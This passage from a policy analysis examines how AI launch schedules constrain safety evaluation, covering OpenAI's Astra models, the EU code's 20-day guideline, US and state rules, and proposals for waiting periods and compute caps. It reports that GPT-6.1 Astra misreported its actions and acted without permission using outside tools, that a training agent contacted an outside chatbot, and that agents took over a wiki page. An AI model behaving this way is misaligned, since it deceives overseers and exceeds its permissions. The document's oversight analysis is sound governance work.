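The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model with stronger safeguards, so the rating changed the release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers and admitted that this would also block some legitimate security work. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying customers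 were due to get it within days.

OpenAI had taken the possibility of a Critical rating seriously since 7 August, so it had almost four weeks to strengthen its safeguards, rather than only two days to act on the finding. As with Opus 4, the company acted before it had a final answer. OpenAI cited as a precedent the precautions it took in June 2025, when its models were approaching a threshold for dangerous biological ability.

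The breach also interrupted training related to Astra, so it may have delayed the launch by an unknown amount. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework during the same weeks. Most of the changes it described made the framework stricter, but a company can also loosen its rules shortly before a launch, as Anthropic did before Opus 4.

### A cancelled October launch

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training made unauthorised contact with a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitoring detected the contact within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause activity if they couldn't dismiss one of its most serious alerts within 30 minutes.

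The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, so the pause gave evaluators little or no extra time with them.

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had been aiming for an October launch. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

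Some news reports called this a delay and others a cancellation. Cancellation seems more accurate because OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer.

This is the clearest public case of a finding that stopped a launch close to its planned date. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update even though some testers thought it felt slightly off. This time, the researchers had test results that they could compare with those of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already considered safe enough to release. Such comparisons help when time is short because evaluators can run the same tests on both models without first agreeing on an absolute limit. After the 2025 update, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as a reason to block a launch.

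Conditions were unusually favourable for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, however. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had new models (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due at the White House, when the industry was under pressure over safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Altman had joined other AI leaders in calling for a slowdown.

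Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the same results would have stopped the launch in a quieter month, or if a rival had been well ahead. Outsiders also can't tell how much harm the decision prevented. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but told the Science Media Centre that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

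### Anthropic's hold on general releases

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved (Amodei, 2026). He presented the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation the essay proposes. The pause therefore looks more like a change of policy than a response to one test or incident.

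If a launch depends on a condition instead of a date, a slow evaluation postpones the launch without reducing the time evaluators have. But Anthropic still decides when its filters are good enough. It had released Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, so the hold probably did it little harm at first. The harm will grow once Anthropic has another model ready and its rivals have released theirs.

### Triggers, thresholds and costs

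The table compares the cases. "Tests" here means evaluations the company had planned, not incidents it discovered through monitoring or after something went wrong.

| Case | Trigger | When the finding came | Threshold set beforehand | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Tests | Before launch | Yes | Extra safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tests | Before general release | No rule required the restriction | Lost general sales |
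| OpenAI's long-running model | Incidents | During limited internal use | None reported | Interrupted internal use |
| OpenAI's August pause | Incident and early test results | During research | Only for hacking ability | Delayed research |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests | First warning almost four weeks before launch | Yes | Extra safeguards and blocked security work |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident | During training | None reported | 11 days of training and evaluation |
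| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests | Days or weeks before the planned launch | A "bar" that OpenAI didn't define publicly | Lost October launch |
| Anthropic's November hold | Company policy | Before future launches | Better filters | Later general releases |

Incidents mostly led the companies to pause training or internal use, while planned tests led them to change what they released. This may be because the incidents involved models still in research, while the last tests before a launch involve a model the company is about to sell. The strongest reactions to incidents are therefore weak evidence of how a company treats a worrying test result just before launch.

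GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model whose launch a company is known to have cancelled. Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra launched with extra safeguards, and Mythos Preview launched to fewer users. When they can, companies apparently prefer to change how they release a model rather than cancel its launch.

Setting a threshold in advance helped with Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra because the companies had already decided how to respond to a worrying result, and they could act even if a model only might have crossed the threshold. But neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed a published threshold that required the company to withhold it. A threshold would have helped little with GPT-6.1 Astra unless someone had thought to write one for honesty about completed actions.

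In every case in the table, the developer made the decision, although the American government limited some other releases in 2026. Under the framework Anthropic used for Opus 4, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, had the final say. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

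Some of these delays also cost little. OpenAI had no customers using its long-running model, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra after it dropped the successor. The Mythos Preview decision is better evidence that a company will accept a substantial cost, because Anthropic had no equally capable model to sell to the general public instead.

### Delays that nobody announces

These cases are a biased sample, because companies are more likely to announce a delay when it makes them look responsible. Looking responsible can help a company recruit: according to Amodei's essay, Anthropic has recruited many people who admired its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He thinks customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on companies. Such pressure may encourage real caution, but it also gives companies a reason to publicise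 their caution and keep quiet about the warnings they overrule.

Suppose evaluators find serious problems before 20 launches. The companies change ten and go ahead with the other ten unchanged. If the companies announce eight of the changes and reporters discover two of the unchanged launches, then in the public record, findings will appear to change launches 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

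Outsiders can also underestimate how much findings matter, because a company may never disclose that a bad result delayed a launch it hadn't yet announced. The public cases therefore can't establish how often findings change a launch, or how quickly they become less likely to do so as the launch date approaches.

Better disclosure of incidents would only partly fix this. Kahn reports that OpenAI failed to disclose an incident in which a group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki. OpenAI's current policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. But a company can postpone a launch because of a bad test result even if no incident has occurred.

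## Rules and company policies on when evaluation happens

Developers made almost all the launch decisions described so far, usually under rules they had written themselves. Laws and company policies can limit this freedom by fixing how long testing lasts, when it starts, or what a company must establish before launch. A rule that protects testing time may not affect the launch decision, because a company can give evaluators a full month and then overrule them.

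### Twenty business days in the EU

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed public rules on timing. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

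Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies that follow the code get a "presumption of conformity", but under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

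The code requires that evaluators, whether in-house or external, have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because the 20 days are only an example, a company could argue that a familiar automated test needs only a few days.

The guideline covers how long testing lasts but not when it starts. Suppose a company plans to give evaluators its final model on 1 June and launch it on 30 June, but training overruns by two weeks. It can postpone the launch or let evaluators start on 1 June with an earlier checkpoint. Both choices provide about 20 business days of testing, but evaluators who start with the checkpoint have the final model for only half of them.

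The code's definition of "appropriate" is also flexible. It can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and best practice means whatever developers generally accept. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information would count as best practice, while the state of the art would require grey-box access and substantial information. If every developer gave evaluators one week, a company might claim that this was best practice. Regulators would have good grounds to reject that claim, because the code gives 20 days as its example and expects companies to use at least the state of the art in many cases.

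A company can skip external evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that met the code's conditions. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. This is a sensible way to save time on small updates, but the code doesn't explicitly limit how much minor increases can add up if each model becomes the reference for the next.

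The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. A company that ran such a call and then gave the evaluator 20 business days would need about eight weeks. It can avoid most of that delay by recruiting evaluators while training the model.

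### Tests during development and after launch

The code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, which don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation. Companies choose when to run them, based on elapsed time, training compute (the amount of computation used in training), the stage of development or how many people have access, for example. METR (2025) has published example language for a framework under the code, including a separate section on timing. A worrying result should lead to deeper tests, as in UK AISI's tiers, and there is the same risk that the light test misses the problem.

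A company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must also adopt its safety framework at least two weeks before then, which prevents it from writing its first standards in the final days. It can amend the framework later, as long as it explains the changes and gives the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approving it.

The code requires a company to repeat the full assessment when something seriously undermines its earlier conclusions, and at least every six months for its most capable models. The company can skip the six-monthly assessment if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change. A company that launches often may therefore do most of its full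 assessments just before launches, despite the six-month schedule.

### Who decides under the code

The code's strongest rule about launches lets a company proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. That determination must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements in the model after testing. If evaluators had only five days, the company should therefore assume that their results could be less accurate. This resembles Anthropic's approach to Claude Opus 4, except that under the code the company decides the size of the margin.

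Evaluators have no veto, but the company must tell the AI Office whether and how their findings influenced its decision, so managers must at least write down a reason. A company can comply with the code's rules on responsibility by appointing a senior manager to monitor risk who has no role in research or products. This manager would have no power over waivers, unlike the independent authority that the Columbia board recommended for NASA.

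The company's report is due by the time the model goes on the market. To make a launch easier, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must still immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The regulator could therefore receive the full test results three weeks after the public gets the model.

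Regulators may be short of time too. The drafters warned that AI Office staff "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines" and supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it, but sets no minimum length for testing. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The company must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Staff may therefore have been using a new model for weeks before the state receives a summary that covers it.

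*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design and disclose their own practices while government bodies check their claims. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company that promises 20 days of testing is therefore legally bound to do it, and risks much more than one that promises only "appropriate" testing. The law may encourage companies to make vague promises about timing.

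It also allows last-minute changes. A company has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and explain why it made the change. If it relaxed a requirement one week before a launch, it could legally publish its explanation three weeks after the launch.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature passed a version that barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. New York will require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, but neither state guarantees evaluators a minimum amount of time to test a model before launch.

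### Thirty days for the American government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

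The 30-day period ends when the other partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as ending at public release. If those partners then have the model for two weeks before the public launch, the government could start testing more than six weeks before launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government five days would still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

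The order gives the government no power to block a launch and explicitly rules out using this arrangement to create mandatory licensing. But on 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, the public lost access to the models until July.

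Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and that the government had asked for a limited preview. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

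Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also objected to this kind of government access becoming the "long-term default". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no company could treat such a request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from a right-leaning think tank, similarly concludes that the administration had created a preapproval system. The export controls probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, but no public evidence shows what it would have done without them.

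GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of someone outside a company changing a launch at short notice. But it is weak evidence about evaluations because the government hasn't published a test result that explains its request. The 12 days may have given OpenAI and its partners time to find more problems, or they may mainly have given officials time to decide. OpenAI said it had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and strengthening its safeguards, and would continue testing during the preview.

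The government also acted before it had finished designing the voluntary framework. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

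It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If sharing is restricted, evaluators such as UK AISI could lose pre-launch access, no matter how much time the American government gets.

### Compute and calendar triggers

Early company frameworks tied testing to the growth of models, independently of launch dates. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every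 sixfold increase.

Suppose a company trains a model for 160 days at a constant rate, with the same algorithms as before, and uses 16 times the compute of the last model it tested. Anthropic's rule would trigger tests on day 40 and at the end. OpenAI's would trigger them on days 20, 40 and 80 and at the end, and Google DeepMind's only on day 60. A delay late in training would not shorten the earlier tests, but the company would still need to test the release candidate.

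Compute triggers can miss improvements from better tools and further training, so Anthropic also required tests every three months. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its interval to six months, saying this would help it avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and said that standard techniques might have got slightly better performance from models in some tests. A fixed testing schedule can therefore create the same pressure as a launch date if the interval is too short for the work.

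The new version required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. Fourfold growth in effective compute still counted as one sign of a notable increase. The May 2025 change to Anthropic's security requirements did not alter this timing.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision moved further towards periodic assessment. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how the model changes the analysis. If Anthropic released a model every six weeks and a report every six months, it would launch about four models between reports, so much of the assessment would still happen around launches.

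In the revision, Anthropic also gave up its commitment to stop unilaterally if the required safeguards weren't ready, because it feared that less careful developers would continue. This removed a rule that could have overridden a launch date. Two months later, Anthropic still chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release, though no such rule required it.

### Deployment triggers and rival launches

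OpenAI's April 2025 framework focuses on deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents for internal use that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A major change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can also require a new assessment.

The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A rival's launch both puts pressure on OpenAI to release and gives it grounds to relax its requirements, so the clause could make an evaluation's findings less likely to hold up a release when that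 pressure is growing. The conditions limit this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

In November 2026 OpenAI added reviews both before a model moves from research to staff use and before its release. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. A review before staff use can protect against harm inside the company, and it happens when OpenAI has probably promised customers less than it has by release. OpenAI still conducts the reviews itself.

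The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before an external launch if a model has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it extends the reviews to large-scale internal deployment.

Meta's and xAI's rules depend more on results than on timing. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta won't release a model it rates as high risk until it has reduced the risk, and it stops developing a model it rates as critical. The framework doesn't guarantee testers a minimum amount of time. xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical limits for deployment, such as requiring that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. A company can check such a limit quickly, but a pass is weak evidence of how the model handles requests the questions don't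 cover.

### Requirements and practice

The table compares four requirements with the clearest evidence of how they worked.

| Rule | Requirement | Practice | Who could stop or restrict the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Published access since 2025 has mostly been three weeks or less | The company, or the Commission under the AI Act |
| US order | Up to 30 days of government access before other partners | The government asked for limits on GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready | The company on paper; the government also used export controls |
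| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Tests every three months, as well as at compute triggers | One set finished three days late, and the interval later doubled | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | Tests before release and during training | About one week for GPT-4o's final tests | OpenAI |

The low figures for the EU code don't prove that companies broke it. Some of the evaluations took place before the code applied, the companies' own teams may have had longer, and the code gives 20 days only as an example.

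The EU guideline, the American order and Anthropic's reporting calendar all deal with timing, but none of them lets an evaluator stop a launch. Meta's and xAI's thresholds can stop one, but a company that tests too briefly may never discover that its model has crossed them. The EU code comes closest to tying the launch decision to testing time, because under its safety margin a company that cuts testing short is supposed to require a better result before it launches.

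## The debate over separating evaluation from launch schedules

Most evaluation still happens in the weeks before a launch, regardless of how much time the rules recommend. METR wants companies to test models before their own staff start using them, and has also begun to assess companies on a regular schedule. Others want a law requiring developers to wait a fixed time before deploying a new model. OpenAI argues that developers have to learn some things about a model during a limited release, because no set of tests covers everything it will do.

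### Testing before staff use the model

In January 2025, METR asked companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It argued that testing just before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, because a car with bad brakes harms nobody while it stays in the factory. METR thought powerful AI was more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, which can harm the public long before a product goes on sale.

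Evaluating a model only after training it is too late to address the risk of theft, because someone can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if it withdraws the model from public and internal use. METR therefore also wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle.

Early evaluation is difficult because forecasts can be wrong and early checkpoints are unfinished. METR had trouble measuring what GPT-5.6 Sol could already do, and predicting the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet is harder. Along with early tests, METR asked for continued testing before release, better security, monitoring of internal use and protection for whistleblowers. An early test that misses something can still be useful if a later one follows, but a developer that tests twice needs more testers or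 has to do less each time.

Testing a model before staff start using it probably does more to help the developer act on findings than to improve the findings themselves. A developer that learns of a flaw at that stage can retrain the model without disappointing customers. However, testers see a less finished model and may not get more time with it. Staff may also be impatient to start using the new model, because their research is slower without it. The start of internal use can become a deadline too, as it did in Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview.

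### Assessing companies on a calendar

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tried a schedule that wasn't tied to any particular model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, followed by a single public report on all four. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

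METR designed the exercise to be repeated and ran another from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage.

An assessment like this can include a model before its developer has announced it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview from 24 February, within METR's first window and weeks before the public heard of the model. The assessors also examine a company's monitoring and security, which testing one model through an API barely covers.

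On the other hand, many models launch between assessments. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 all launched after the first window closed and before the second opened. METR continued to evaluate individual models, including two of these, so it treats scheduled assessments as an addition to launch testing. That seems right, because METR's findings about a company's monitoring in March are probably still useful in June, but test scores from March are little help in judging a model released in June.

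METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If one had withdrawn after seeing a damaging private report, readers would have known only about the companies that stayed. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

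The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a clear improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them, and made small corrections in response. But METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

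Scheduling assessments by the calendar rather than by launches can improve their findings, because METR can take another week if it needs one. It does much less to make companies act on those findings. A report on a whole company may arrive when managers have no decision to make, and nobody has to act on it. A law or a company's own policy could add pressure by barring new launches until managers had answered the last report, but that would tie assessments to launches again.

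### A minimum wait before internal use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, is the most detailed proposal for a fixed wait. Under this proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each checkpoint. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until X days had passed. Lawmakers would set X at 10 days at first and might raise it to 90, because failures in long tasks or among groups of agents take longer to find.

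The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below an absolute level of capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the permission. Someone outside the company would have to grant this waiver, unlike the waivers NASA's booster manager gave himself before Challenger.

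Ten calendar days contain six to eight working days, no more than many outside evaluators already get. In the earlier example of a model with 20 problems and a 5% daily chance of finding each one, testers would find about eight problems in 10 days and 19 in 60. Extending the wait from 60 days to 90 would add less than one problem to that total. The longer wait is easier to justify if some problems are much harder to find or emerge only after weeks of work.

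Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what slowing AI development would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version. The hash rule is at least specific enough to criticise. Its weakest point is the phrase "substantially more capable". A developer has to test a model to know whether the rule covers it, and a quick test may miss the ability that should have triggered the wait. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly says a model isn't covered, which encourages caution but doesn't solve the measurement problem.

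Dario Amodei's version is instead meant to set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build better ones. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei suggests a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

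The waiting period would restrict research but not sales. A company could still release a model on the first day of the wait, after the same rushed tests as now, so the wait alone wouldn't protect evaluations from launch deadlines. Other parts of Amodei's plan would do more, by requiring companies to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and by having government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the model.

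Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, or ten working days, which is as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company has also moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

Postponing pretraining gives evaluators time to prepare, though no model to test. They could use that time to build the kind of hard tasks that METR lacked when Claude Mythos 5 arrived. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic has therefore made the date conditional on its progress, although it will judge that progress itself.

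### Whether the wait becomes a new deadline

The best argument for waiting periods is that they preserve testing time when training runs late. If training overruns by ten days, a company with a fixed launch date loses ten days of testing, because the date when testing ends doesn't move. A company with a 30-day waiting period still has 30 days to test, and starts using the model ten days late.

Under a 30-day minimum, testers who spend the first week repairing a scaffold still have only 23 days left, and the staff who expect the model on day 31 will be as impatient as customers waiting for a launch. Developers may also start to treat the minimum as the normal length of an evaluation, even for a model that needs twice as long.

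A fixed wait also does not by itself make a company act on bad results. Under the simplest form of the rule, a developer could find a serious flaw on day 20 and still use the model on day 31.

Retraining the model during the wait makes this worse, because the new weights have a new hash and the 30-day clock starts again. If the developer spends five days fixing the flaw and files the new checkpoint on day 25, its staff can't use it until day 55. Adding a filter or ignoring the flaw leaves the weights unchanged and adds no delay. The rule would make the most thorough repair the slowest, as a launch date does.

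annawang mentions another option, which is to count the wait from any earlier checkpoint that is sufficiently similar to the one the company finally uses. A developer could then fix a small flaw without starting again. But somebody would have to decide what counts as similar, which is as hard here as it is for UK AISI's proxy models. A developer could also make many small changes that add up to a large one.

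A hash doesn't cover the software around the model either. A team could file the weights, test them with a basic scaffold, and give staff a much better scaffold on the day the wait ended. The agent staff used might then be considerably more capable than the one the testers saw, even with identical weights.

The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang considered banning this but decided against it, partly because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and partly because research would continue during the pause, so the company could make a sudden jump when training resumed. But allowing training to continue creates a queue of checkpoints. A developer that submits one every ten days always has three in testing under a 30-day rule and nine under a 90-day rule. Unless it hires more testers, each checkpoint waits a long time and gets little attention.

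The wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition, such as making a convincing argument that the model is safe. A bad result could then prolong the wait, and testers would have no fixed deadline. However, such conditions depend on judgements that people will dispute. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A fixed number of days is much easier to enforce, because an auditor can check it without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

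### What waiting would cost

Two groups have estimated how much a waiting period would slow AI development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the delay to two earlier milestones. The table shows their results.

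| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months later, for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

The delay can be longer than the wait because each model helps to build the next. It isn't many times longer, because research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

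A hypothetical example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that every new model takes the same amount of research, and that each doubles the speed of the research that follows. Without a wait, a company builds four models in 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, for a total of 11.25 months. If it has to wait two months before using each new model in its research, it works with the previous model for up to two months, and the four models take 6, 4, 2.5 and 1.5 months, for a total of 14. The delay is 2.75 months, which is longer than one wait but less than half of the six months that three waits add up to.

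Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly progress will speed up once AI does the research, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions. They assume the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could avoid some waits by improving its models in small steps. The 14-day figures assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has described its own wait as an experiment.

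Anthropic's pretraining delay has a much smaller effect in the same model. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, but thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When training starts in January, it can presumably use better methods than were available in November.

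Gould and Bostock treat the 126-day delay as a disappointment because it falls short of the extra year or two that Amodei had argued, in an earlier essay, could greatly reduce the risk. But someone mainly concerned with evaluation could see it as good news. If the model is roughly right, giving testers 60 days with every new AI model before it contributed to research would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

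### Capping computing power

The AI Futures Project also proposes limiting the share of computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by a year. In their example, a company uses 66% for this purpose, so the cap would leave it with less than a quarter of its former research computing. By contrast, a wait withholds only the newest model and lets the rest of the research continue.

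Despite that gap, elifland and romeo (2026), in the project's own *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as similar to waits or only slightly better, and say they may change their minds. They would combine the two if politics allowed, because the cap slows research immediately while the wait has more lasting benefits. Their waits are also longer than Amodei's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had floated allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist AI research.

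A cap gives evaluators no guaranteed time with a model, so it is mainly a way to slow development. It could free computing power for safety tests, which would help with elicitation, but that depends on what counts as capabilities research. In a fuller version of the proposal on its own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also helps safety. A better scaffold built for a hacking test might count, which would give a developer close to its limit a reason to do less elicitation.

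Either policy needs an auditor who can see what a company's computers are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could otherwise do forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors. The hash rule has this weakness because a hash identifies the weights but can't show whether anyone has run them.

Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job, including the user, the time and any model that staff are running. An auditor could compare those entries with the date the company filed each checkpoint. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error in such disclosures to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. That may be good enough for a cap, but a company could do a lot of secret research with a new model on 6% of its computers.

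### Competition and regulatory capture

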